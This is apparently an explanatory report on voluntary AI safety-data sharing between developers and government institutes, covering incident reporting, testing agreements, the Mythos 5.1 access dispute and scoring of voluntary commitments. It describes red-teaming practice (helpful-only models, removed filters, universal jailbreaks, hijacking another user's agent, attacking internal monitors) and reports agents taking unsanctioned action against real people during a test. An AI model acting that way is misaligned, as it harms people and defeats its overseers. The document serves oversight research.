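# Voluntary data sharing between industry and government for AI safety research

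## What is shared, why, and how delivery is measured

In voluntary data sharing between industry and government, companies and public bodies give each other data, or access to systems, that no law requires them to give, under an agreement the giver may leave. The most important material for AI safety research is safety data, meaning records that help show how a system fails or how people misuse it, such as crashes, near misses, misuse attempts and test results. These programmes cover chatbots and the models behind them, cars that brake or drive themselves, and computer security.

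Sharing is useful because companies and governments know different things. A company that runs an AI model can see what people ask it, what it answers, and what goes wrong. According to a note from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, many firms gather user complaints, bug reports and flagged model flaws, which serve some of the same purposes as incident records but aren't called that. Some firms also investigate misuse. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists two reports from that year in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described real attempts to exploit Claude and how it detected them. Outsiders can read these reports but not the underlying conversations, which the company keeps.

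Governments have classified knowledge about weapons and hostile states, large public records, and a duty to protect the public. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), governments bring expertise in national security fields such as cybersecurity to the testing of the company's models. CAISI is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and UK AISI is the UK AI Security Institute. Neither developers nor governments can easily judge a danger alone, because a developer may not recognise a question that would help someone build a weapon, and the officials who would recognise it don't see what people ask the model.

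### Four things called data sharing

People use "data sharing" for at least four kinds of transaction. One is handing over a dataset, a copy of records that the recipient can analyse in ways the giver did not plan and combine with records from elsewhere. Another is sending an incident or threat report, in which the giver has already chosen the event and written the account of it.

With model access, an outsider runs or inspects an AI model, and the test produces the data. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced CAISI agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for this kind of testing before release. Lastly, a company may answer a questionnaire about its safety practices, which gives the reader the company's own description but no records to check it against.

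These differences complicate any count of what is shared. Ten thousand crash records, forty threat reports, two weeks with an unreleased model and a twelve-page reply to a ministry cannot be combined into a meaningful total, and a tally of signed agreements measures none of them. Safety pledges can also involve no sharing with government. Six companies signed a White House accord in September 2026, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out the deadlines they later accepted: an internal monitoring team, an external auditor and a published roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026, then minimum internal standards and, if possible, a board committee review by 31 January 2027. These five steps may well make the models safer, but none involves sending records to a public body.

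The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from the industry body for developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. It describes information sharing as continuous, multidirectional and dependent on trust. It describes incident reporting as formal notice to an authority after an event that meets set criteria, usually required by a law or order. A company can therefore share a great deal of information without reporting any incidents, or the reverse.

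### What each side wants

For firms, the most practical motive is a larger sample. Serious failures are rare, and one company may see too few to find a pattern. Near misses are far more common. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) cites a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. But each firm sees only its own near misses. Carmakers that pool records on driver assistance features, such as automatic emergency braking, get a larger sample than any of them could collect alone.

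Expert testing is a second reason to share data, and it serves the interests of both industry and government. The AI Security Institute says its work with developers is meant to improve governments' understanding of AI's risks and to help developers strengthen their systems.

Reputation can also motivate sharing. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing*, written for the US Congress in June 2015, suggests that a firm may share news of an attack to look like a good corporate citizen when the threat to its profits is small. This motive is perhaps weakest for records of grave failures, where it would be most useful.

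Future regulation gives companies another reason to share. Tech Newsday's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to share AI models with U.S. government* notes that firms in voluntary testing help define technical standards and risk thresholds that could later become formal requirements. Companies may also hope that cooperating will help them avoid mandatory rules. That motive is hard to document because they have little reason to state it, but it is consistent with what has happened. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reported in September 2026 that the United States would stay with self-regulation after the companies signed the accord.

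Governments want foresight above all, because officials who learn of a new capability on the day of its release have to make policy in a hurry. They also need evidence for technical standards, since without test results they can only guess where to set the threshold for a dangerous capability. They want material for research as well, both their own and that of outside scientists. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of what can go wrong when policymakers lack information. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act did not address foundation models, the broadly capable systems on which chatbots run.

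### Early proposals

In 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published Mulani and Whittlestone's *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, which starts from the need for foresight. That week, three leading AI companies had pledged to give the UK government "early access" to models. Public information was meanwhile getting scarcer. OpenAI, for example, had released GPT-4 without disclosing its design or the computing power used to train it. After interviewing policy researchers, officials and company staff, Mulani and Whittlestone proposed a voluntary pilot in which developers would send "training run reports" to the Office for Artificial Intelligence, a government policy unit.

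The reports would cover only the few models above some level of computing power or generality. Each would contain the results of capability tests, including tests for dangerous abilities such as cyber-offence and weapon design. It would also list the amount of computation and the number, type and location of the chips. Developers would file a first version ideally at least a month before training began, another at least a month before release, and updates along the way. One policy manager and two technical experts could run the scheme.

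Mulani and Whittlestone did not think model access could replace such reports. A developer may have run tests that the government lacks the skill to repeat. Officials cannot learn some facts, such as the quantity of chips, by using a model. And a developer can report before the model is finished. They worried that under their plan sensitive details might leak to competitors or criminals, and that developers might stop running tests whose results could embarrass them. To address the second worry, they suggested assurances about how officials would use the information, and possibly protection from liability.

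A year later Kolt and colleagues, from universities, GovAI and Google DeepMind among others, designed a wider framework. Developers would tell governments about training, uses, risks and safeguards. Other developers and independent experts would receive only the parts on risks and safeguards. For example, an incident report sent to them would describe the hazardous use but leave out the model's architecture and training data. Developers would have to contribute information to receive any. To protect reputations, reports to competitors could omit the developer's name, although Kolt and colleagues concede that readers might guess it from the tests described.

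They also asked that the recipient have information security, technical competence, the capacity to act, and independence. Independence has since come into question in Washington, and a company deciding what to share has to consider who else will read it. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at the Commerce Department's AI center, by then named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

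In 2023 an order by President Biden required developers to give the US government information about their most computationally demanding models. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), this oversight ended when the administration changed. As of November 2025, Wei and Heim found incident reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI in only four jurisdictions: China, the European Union, California and South Korea. A report that a developer must file in California may therefore be optional at the federal level.

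### Why firms hold back

Even firms that would all gain from sharing may not share. Suppose five firms hold useful safety records. Contributing costs a firm 3, in any unit, and each contribution is worth 1 to every firm, the contributor included. A firm that shares alone pays 3, receives 1 and loses 2. If all five share, each receives 5, pays 3 and gains 2. Full sharing clearly beats none, yet each firm's own choice looks like this:

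| Other firms sharing | Gain if this firm shares | Gain if it withholds | Gain if it withholds and only contributors receive data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

Under open access, withholding leaves a firm better off by 2 in every row, so self-interested firms all withhold and end with nothing. Economists call this free riding. This outcome occurs whenever *b* < *c* < *nb*, where *b* is the value of one contribution to one firm, *c* is the cost of contributing and *n* is the number of firms. In this example, *b* = 1, *c* = 3 and *n* = 5, so the condition holds.

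A firm gains by sharing, whatever the others do, only if the cost of sharing is below 1. If a common data format cuts the cost to 2, full sharing yields 3 each, but a lone contributor still loses 1. If 2 of the original 3 were expected legal costs, a law that removed them would leave a cost of 1, at which a firm is indifferent, and any further saving would lead it to share. A mandate instead penalizes withholding. If the fine is certain and exceeds 2, every firm shares and each gains 2.

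The last column shows the reciprocity rule of Kolt and colleagues. Joining is worth more than staying out once three others contribute, but not when fewer than two do. The scheme can therefore settle with everyone in or everyone out, and somebody has to get the first few firms to join together. Kolt and colleagues suggest a deposit that developers would get back by taking part in good faith. A deposit above 2 would have the same effect as the fine.

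Firms also differ in size. If one large firm values each contribution at 4, it gains 1 by sharing alone, and the others can use its data without sharing their own. Nearly all of the resulting pool then comes from one firm.

The example treats a contribution as fixed, but contributions can vary. In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) modelled two firms that share a portion of what they learn from their security spending. Sharing made any given level of security cheaper, so both firms could benefit. But each firm spent less on security once it could draw on the other's work, and each had reason to break the agreement. Gordon and his colleagues concluded that even mandated sharing would probably not deliver its benefits without further incentives. A mandate can also make companies share information without ensuring its quality. For example, Wei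 and Heim describe US state laws that exempted breaches of encrypted data from notification. Companies then did not report these breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds a free-rider problem among frontier AI developers. It argues that a mandate could raise their profits as well as public welfare if it prevented an AI accident comparable to the 1979 Three Mile Island reactor accident and the resulting loss of trust.

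Several obstacles discourage data sharing. Firms are reluctant to give competitors lessons they paid for. Logs and crash records can identify people, which raises privacy concerns. A firm's own account of a failure could be used as evidence against it in court, and firms also fear that an agency might respond to a candid report with an investigation or a fine. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so some exchanges look risky even when their purpose is safety. Secrecy limits what governments can share when they hold classified facts, and what developers can share when a description of a flaw would help an attacker. Preparing data also costs money, since someone has to extract the records, remove personal details and explain what the fields mean.

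Some of these fears may be exaggerated. The Congressional Research Service found that the share price of Target, a US retailer, was 19% higher three months after news of its 2013 data breach than before it, a larger rise than at three competitors. One company's share price is weak evidence, and the Service accepts that such fears may still be the main reason firms withhold information. An association of centres that exchange security information told government auditors that the benefits of sharing are "often difficult to discern", while the risks and costs are direct. Antitrust worries have also persisted. A 2015 US law exempted the sharing of cyber threat information from antitrust law, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes a similar exemption for AI safety. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still lists antitrust, liability and contracts among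 the barriers to be addressed.

Sources disagree most sharply about near misses. The Frontier Model Forum argues that voluntary channels generally suit near misses better than formal reporting does, and that overly broad mandates could discourage firms from sharing early warnings. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that voluntary systems are unlikely to get developers to report near misses that could damage their reputations, and that some mandatory disclosure will probably be necessary. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a proposal to make reporting mandatory for the most serious events and voluntary for near misses.

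Evidence from other industries supports both camps. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million voluntary reports since 1975. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs the system and removes identifying details, and the aviation regulator cannot use the reports for enforcement, with certain exceptions. American railways copied the model, also under NASA, and 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers, who compete hard and already disclose little, would behave like airlines.

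### Five measures of delivery

The railway figure measures participation, meaning how many of the organisations that could contribute do so, and which are missing. The missing organisations are seldom a random sample. New York State found that 60% of large banking organisations but only 25% of small ones belonged to the financial sector's information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), through which organisations exchange security threat reports. The gap existed even though the lowest membership tier was free. Membership is also a poor measure of contribution. The Congressional Research Service mentions a food industry ISAC that closed because too little information was shared.

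Volume is the number of records, reports or tests that arrived. It needs to be compared with something, ideally the number of events that occurred. More is not always better, and the Frontier Model Forum warns of "low-value noise", information without context or clear relevance to the recipient's decisions.

Concentration is the share of data that comes from the largest contributor or contributors. If one member of a twenty-member pool supplies most of the data, the pool is closer to a single company's dataset than to an industry's, and it may collapse if that company leaves. It also matters who the main contributors are. Wei and Heim note that most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society, not from the companies whose systems failed.

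A date and a category are enough to count incidents, but finding the cause of one usually requires the sequence of events, the version of the system and the conditions of use. Wei and Heim find that existing public databases of AI incidents often lack the information needed to draw safety lessons. Removing names, locations and design details protects contributors who are reluctant to share, but it can also remove the information that explains what happened.

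The last measure is use, meaning whether anyone changed a product, wrote a standard or published a finding because of the data. This is the hardest measure for outsiders to assess. The Frontier Model Forum reports that a year of sharing among its member firms led to concrete safety and security improvements, but its brief does not describe any of them. The brief also warns that having a channel for receiving reports does not guarantee that the recipient has the staff and procedures to act on them.

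## What AI developers give government testing institutes

Developers of frontier models give governments considerable access to their models but very little data. Under agreements with CAISI in the United States and AISI in the UK, developers let officials run a model, often before public release and sometimes with its safety features switched off. The officials look for dangerous abilities and tell the developer which safeguards failed. These tests produce new safety data, but developers mostly keep their existing records about users to themselves.

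### The agreements

Britain's arrangements came first. Leading developers promised the UK early access to their models in 2023, and its institute had begun testing models before release by February 2024, according to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*. Haven (2024), in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit*, found that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had kept the promise by June 2024, but that OpenAI had shared models after launch and possibly not before. In April 2024, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that testing before release was "a nice idea, but very difficult to implement".

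In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to provide the US institute with models before and after release. The parties did not publish the agreements in full. Haven notes that their announcement set out no consequences for a developer that disregarded a test result and did not define which results would call for action.

In November 2024 the US institute recruited help from the rest of the government by setting up a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). Its first members came from the Department of Defense, including the National Security Agency; the Department of Energy, including ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. These agencies supply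 much of the weapons and security knowledge that developers lack.

CAISI renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Its parent agency, NIST, disclosed this in May 2026, when CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as partners. The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* identifies the earlier partners as OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's announcement did not reproduce any terms, so outsiders cannot compare the 2024 agreements with their replacements.

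UK AISI has formed its own partnerships. It signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025, began work with the voice AI company ElevenLabs in February 2026, and announced a partnership with Microsoft on the same day as the American deal. Its announcement *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* describes joint research on how to evaluate high-risk capabilities and safeguards, and on how conversational AI behaves with users in sensitive situations. The announcement doesn't include the partnership's terms and refers readers to Microsoft for more information.

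*Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, from Microsoft, gives slightly more detail, mainly about the American work. Microsoft and NIST will develop "shared frameworks, datasets, and workflows" for adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. These datasets appear to be materials for running tests, not records of how people use Microsoft's products. Such records could help the British study of sensitive conversations, but Microsoft does not say whether it will supply any.

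### What changes hands

Developers can give testers a copy of a model before its training is finished. They save these copies, called checkpoints or snapshots, at intervals during training. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared developers' testing practices, using company documents and survey answers. It found that OpenAI had given outside testers early checkpoints of GPT-5 Thinking as well as the final candidates for launch, and that Anthropic had given UK AISI an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. An early copy leaves more time to fix problems, but the released model may behave differently because training continues. Giving testers both an early and a late copy, as OpenAI did, reduces that uncertainty.

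Testers usually send prompts to a model through an interface and receive its answers, while the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, remain on the developer's computers. This lets testers observe what the model does but gives them limited means of finding out why. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a more demanding standard for the developers that sign it. Its examples of adequate access for independent evaluators include access to a model's internal activations and written reasoning.

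The developer may also remove safeguards, because testers cannot measure a model's ability to provide useful information about a pathogen if it refuses to discuss it. The developer can supply a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that teaches the model to refuse, and can switch off the separate filters that inspect requests and answers. OpenAI and xAI reported giving at least one outside tester a helpful-only model without filters, whereas Google DeepMind reported only switching off the filters. NIST says developers "frequently" supply CAISI with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed, and that the agreements also support testing in classified environments.

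With the safeguards back in place, testers can measure how hard it is to get past them. They work faster if they know how the defences operate, and developers have been fairly open about this. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that between May and August 2025 OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, internal policy guidance and access to the models it uses to monitor safety. Anthropic gave the US and UK governments access to a classifier, a program that sorts text, which it uses to detect attempts to get round Claude's safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies provided "non-public tooling and safeguard details". By July 2026 the institute was also attacking frontier companies' internal monitors to look for weaknesses.

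Sharing policy documents and prototype software is closer to handing over data than offering a session with a model is, because the recipient can study the material at leisure. However, these materials are not datasets about failures. CyberScoop reports that the two companies gave researchers access to training data, but its detailed account of what each supplied does not list any, and neither does UK AISI's shorter account. Access might also mean only viewing the data on the company's own systems.

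No developer in these accounts gives the institutes users' conversations or logs of attempted misuse. The institutes can therefore learn what a model could do for an attacker, but not how often attackers try or succeed.

### What testers found

Finally, the institutes report their findings to the developer, with clear results. OpenAI's work with CAISI revealed two new weaknesses in a product that acts on a user's behalf. OpenAI's engineers first thought that other protections made these weaknesses useless to an attacker, but researchers combined them with a known technique and took over another user's agent in about half of their attempts. Anthropic learned of several ways around Claude's protections and considered one so serious that it restructured its safeguards instead of patching the flaw.

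The companies chose which of these examples to disclose, so they aren't evidence of what share of reported flaws developers fixed. UK AISI's own results cover more systems. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, states that its testers had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that overrides safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, in every system they tested. But some defences were improving. For biological misuse, finding such a technique took about 40 times as much expert effort on one model as on another released six months earlier. Progress varied greatly by developer and type of request, and the comparison involves only two models, so it doesn't establish how much of the improvement came from government testing.

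### How many tests, and how many published

UK AISI tested 16 models in its first year (MLex, *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*) and had tested more than 30 by December 2025. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some on unreleased models.

The British and American totals count different things. One model can go through several evaluations, so CAISI's 40 evaluations could cover 40 models or far fewer. NIST doesn't break the total down by company or by whether the test came before or after release. Its web page for the center had no newer total in November 2026. Neither institute's count shows how many frontier models were released without a government test, which readers would need to know to judge coverage.

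Far fewer results reach the public. UK AISI wrote in December 2025 that it had so far shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. Judging by titles and summaries, six posts on its list up to late October 2026 report evaluations of a named OpenAI or Anthropic model:

| Date | Models | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Joint UK and US test before release |
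| December 2024 | OpenAI o1 | Joint UK and US test before release |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release Opus 4.5 | Actions against the developer's or user's intentions |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Cyber capabilities |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Cyber capabilities |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Unsanctioned attacks in simulations |

Two more posts are about an incident during a test of Anthropic's Mythos 5. None of the posts' titles or summaries mentions a model from Google DeepMind, Microsoft or xAI. Some other findings appear in developers' own documents, and the institute's trends report combines results without attributing most of them to a particular model.

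Testing institutes have good reason to keep some results private. The AI Security Institute explained in an account of its first year that its results often contain sensitive material. It also warned that its tests are not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses a model as safe. When results stay private, a developer can truthfully announce that a government tested its model, but the public cannot find out whether the test went well.

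Both institutes have published assessments of Chinese models with open weights, which anyone can download. CAISI assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and UK AISI compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed models. The institutes can test such models and publish the results without the developer's agreement, which may partly explain why these models feature so prominently in the public record.

### The conditions of testing

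The terms on which developers admit testers affect what a test can find. The Future of Life Institute's comparison gives these conditions for models released in 2025:

| Developer | Longest continuous access before release | Least restricted version provided | Publication of findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Over 2 weeks, up to 3 | Helpful-only, no filters | Company must approve findings from before release |
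| Google DeepMind | Over 3 weeks, up to 5 | Filters off | Company staff write the reports |
| xAI | Over 5 weeks | Helpful-only, no filters | After company review and possible redaction |
| Anthropic | Not given | Not given | After company review and possible redaction |

These are the most generous terms that any outside tester, including private firms, received. Google DeepMind and xAI did not name their testers, so the longest testing windows may not have gone to a government. Meta provided no comparable information.

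Two or three weeks is little time to design tests, run them, check surprising results and let the developer respond. The problem grows as safeguards improve. If the effort needed to find a serious flaw rises another fortyfold, testers with the same time and staff could miss flaws that a patient attacker would eventually find. Google DeepMind and xAI also cap the number of requests testers can make, though at higher levels than for ordinary customers.

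Restrictions on data retention mainly protect the tester. A government's questions can reveal what it knows about weapons, and a developer that kept them could train its next model to do well on the test. Anthropic therefore gives outside testers access without storing their prompts or the model's answers. Google DeepMind and xAI report similar rules, and OpenAI offers this on request where technically feasible. As a result, the developer cannot review the full test afterwards and has to rely on what the tester sends it. The public announcements do not cover how long a government may keep a model's answers.

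No US statute requires this testing. According to The Next Web, companies can withdraw from the CAISI agreements at any time, and the center can neither compel disclosure nor block a release. A developer that found a dangerous ability in its model could legally decline the test and release it anyway. The center had fewer than 200 staff in May 2026, compared with tens of thousands of researchers at the companies. Draft bills in Congress would have given the center permanent authority and made evaluation mandatory.

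The center took its present name after President Trump ordered AI renamed "super intelligence". *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) reports the order alongside the signing of the White House accord. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center leads unclassified evaluations of risks to national security. It also represents American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and works for US dominance of international standards. The center can still run honest tests while doing both jobs, but foreign governments have some reason to want their own results.

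### The dispute over Mythos 5.1

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, for approved partners only. Its predecessors had drawn attention for their ability to find and exploit flaws in software. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to submit the new model to UK AISI, although comparable American organisations had access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* described this as the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model.

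Some British officials privately worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, described fears in the UK that only the US government would end up reviewing frontier AI. Publicly, however, a Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that UK AISI was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release just the previous week.

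Anthropic did not at first explain why it withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI. During a cyber test, UK AISI had found agents running on Mythos 5 taking sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, which could have caused friction. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) noted that the company had not linked its decision to those findings, and later reports pointed to another cause.

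On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior administration official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that the policy applied to every new frontier model "because they're American companies". Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report, says the request came amid White House concern about the cybersecurity risks of increasingly capable models.

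The security argument has some force, because a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software gives an advantage to whoever has it first, and a government may reasonably want time to repair its own systems. This supports a short delay more than it supports open-ended exclusion, especially of an ally whose institute had agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly with its American counterpart and share access to them.

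Anthropic had said in its launch announcement that Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain US organisations, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to foreign partners as quickly as possible. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, as did OpenAI to Bloomberg. A British official confirmed the report. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies had launched on 22 September. UK AISI could presumably still test the public versions of those models, but it could not test copies without safeguards, and its results would come too late to influence the release.

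The White House reversed its position within three weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give Britain early access. The newspaper also reported that Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, had lobbied behind the scenes for the change, which covered Google DeepMind as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026). The White House and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

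Narayan confirmed the next day that testing before release would continue. Stan (2026) reports in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that the minister was "very confident" of access to the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". It is unclear from reports of the reversal whether UK AISI has since received Mythos 5.1.

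Accounts also differ on how much choice the companies had. Stan and Reuters describe a request, while Butcher writes that the White House "ordered" companies to stop sharing. Earlier events make the request harder to distinguish from an order. In June the US government temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect barred foreign users from both. In July CNBC reported that the administration was deciding which organisations could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the administration approved private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of the CNBC story. A company that had recently lost its foreign users because of a government restriction would hesitate to refuse a request from the same government.

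Another government can pressure a developer into ending voluntary access, even when neither the developer nor the institute wants it to end. Britain had no legal claim to the model and recovered its access through diplomacy. The US institute's testing agreements are also voluntary, but it is better placed because the leading developers are American and the US government has export controls and other means of pressure.

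### Sending the computation to the data

Technology may help where secrecy is the obstacle to sharing. In March 2026 CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops open-source software for computing across organisational boundaries. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) gives the aim as evaluating AI rigorously even when the data, the model or the test questions must stay confidential. The partners will use OpenMined's software, including PySyft, and CAISI expects the work to inform voluntary standards. NIST's examples of what to measure are AI's effects on workforces and productivity, so testing for dangerous capabilities may not be the first application.

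The data owner keeps the real records on its own server and gives the researcher an invented sample with the same fields. The researcher writes a program that works on the sample, then submits the program to the owner, who inspects it, runs it on the real records and releases only the result.

Suppose CAISI wanted to know how often people ask a chatbot for help with dangerous chemistry, and how often they get it. The developer holds two million conversations. CAISI's program searches them and returns two counts, 412 dangerous requests and 31 that the chatbot answered. CAISI learns that the safeguards failed for about 7.5% of the dangerous requests, and no official reads a conversation. The testing agreements do not seem to provide this kind of information about real use.

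The answers can still reveal private facts. If CAISI ran the program again without one business customer's conversations and the total fell from 412 to 409, it would learn that the customer's staff had made three dangerous requests. The usual defence is to add a small random error to each answer. An error large enough to hide three requests makes little difference to a total of 412 but would make a total of four unreliable. Rare failures, which safety researchers often care about most, are therefore the hardest to count this way.

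The task is harder when both sides have secrets. In the example, the developer inspects CAISI's program before running it, so the developer would see any classified list of chemicals the program contained. To prevent this, the two sides could run the program on sealed hardware that neither can look into, or use encryption that allows computation on hidden data. The first option requires both to trust the hardware, and the second can be very slow for large models.

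The method also cannot guarantee that the records are complete. A developer might load conversations from one product and leave out another where failures are more common, which would make the answer exact but misleading. An auditor could check the selection, but the company would have to let an outsider see more of its systems. Researchers also cannot browse the raw records, so they might miss kinds of failure they did not think to ask about.

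Above all, the owner still has to agree to run the program. Privacy software makes it easier to agree because trade secrets and personal details stay with the owner, but it doesn't reduce a company's fear of an embarrassing result. It also would not have restored Britain's access in September 2026, because the White House's stated concern was who could use the models first.

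## What AI companies promised to report, and what can be verified

In July 2023, before any of these testing agreements existed, seven AI companies promised the White House that they would share information about risks. This was one of eight voluntary commitments they made. ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, as the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records, and Apple followed in July 2024.

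The second commitment was to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about several kinds of risk, including dangerous capabilities and "attempts to circumvent safeguards". A company could work toward this for years without sharing anything, and the text did not specify which records to share, which agency should receive them or how often. Companies made a firmer commitment to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing shared safety standards. That forum "can facilitate" the exchange of information on threats, but a company could join without contributing anything.

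The July commitments also applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company that stayed slightly behind the leaders would not have had to share anything. For companies that signed in September, the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than each company's own best existing model.

### Scoring the 2023 commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked all 16 signatories against the eight commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence that each company had published about itself by 31 December 2024, excluding leaks and press reports. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and settled the rest in discussion with their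 co-authors.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off and so had less time than the others to act. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Small differences between companies probably mean little, because the scorers often disagreed at first and the paper gives two different averages (17% and 22.9%) for the commitment on protecting model weights.

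Four of the indicators concern information sharing:

| Indicator | Companies credited, out of 16 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Shares information with other companies | 9 | 56.3% |
| Shares information with governments | 2 | 12.5% |
| Belongs to a forum or mechanism for sharing | 16 | 100% |
| Belongs to one that shares information on risks | 7 | 43.8% |

Every company passed the third test by belonging to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which NIST set up. Wang and colleagues did not count membership as sharing with government, because they found no evidence that companies gave the government non-public information through the Consortium. Without this test, the average for information sharing falls from 53% to 37.5%.

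The study credited two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, with sharing information with government. Both received credit for their 2024 agreements to let the US institute test their models. The study credited no company with giving a government records of misuse or failure.

### Silence or absence

A company with a low score may still have shared information with the government. Wang and colleagues counted only information that went beyond public disclosure, so they gave Meta no credit when it pointed to material it had published about its models' capabilities and limits. They also required public evidence that the sharing had taken place, so a company that shared information confidentially and never announced it would have scored zero.

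Google, for example, scored zero for sharing with governments, even though Haven had found that by June 2024, six months before the study's cut-off, Google DeepMind was keeping its promise to give the British government early access. Google may have published too little about the arrangement, or the scorers may have focused mainly on agreements with the American institute.

The method can also give too much credit, because a signed agreement shows that a government is allowed to test a model, not that it has tested it or learned anything.

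On the first anniversary of the commitments, a journalist at *MIT Technology Review* contacted the seven original signatories, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the replies contained more evidence of safety testing and watermarking than of progress on information sharing.

The researchers concede that companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting. They also accept that a company may lack the authority to reveal what it has given a government. They propose including disclosure in future commitments, for example through a report six months after signing that lists what each company did about each promise. In such a report, a company could state that it had sent an agency twelve accounts of attempted misuse, without describing them. The agency could then confirm the number without either side revealing anything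 sensitive.

### The accord of September 2026

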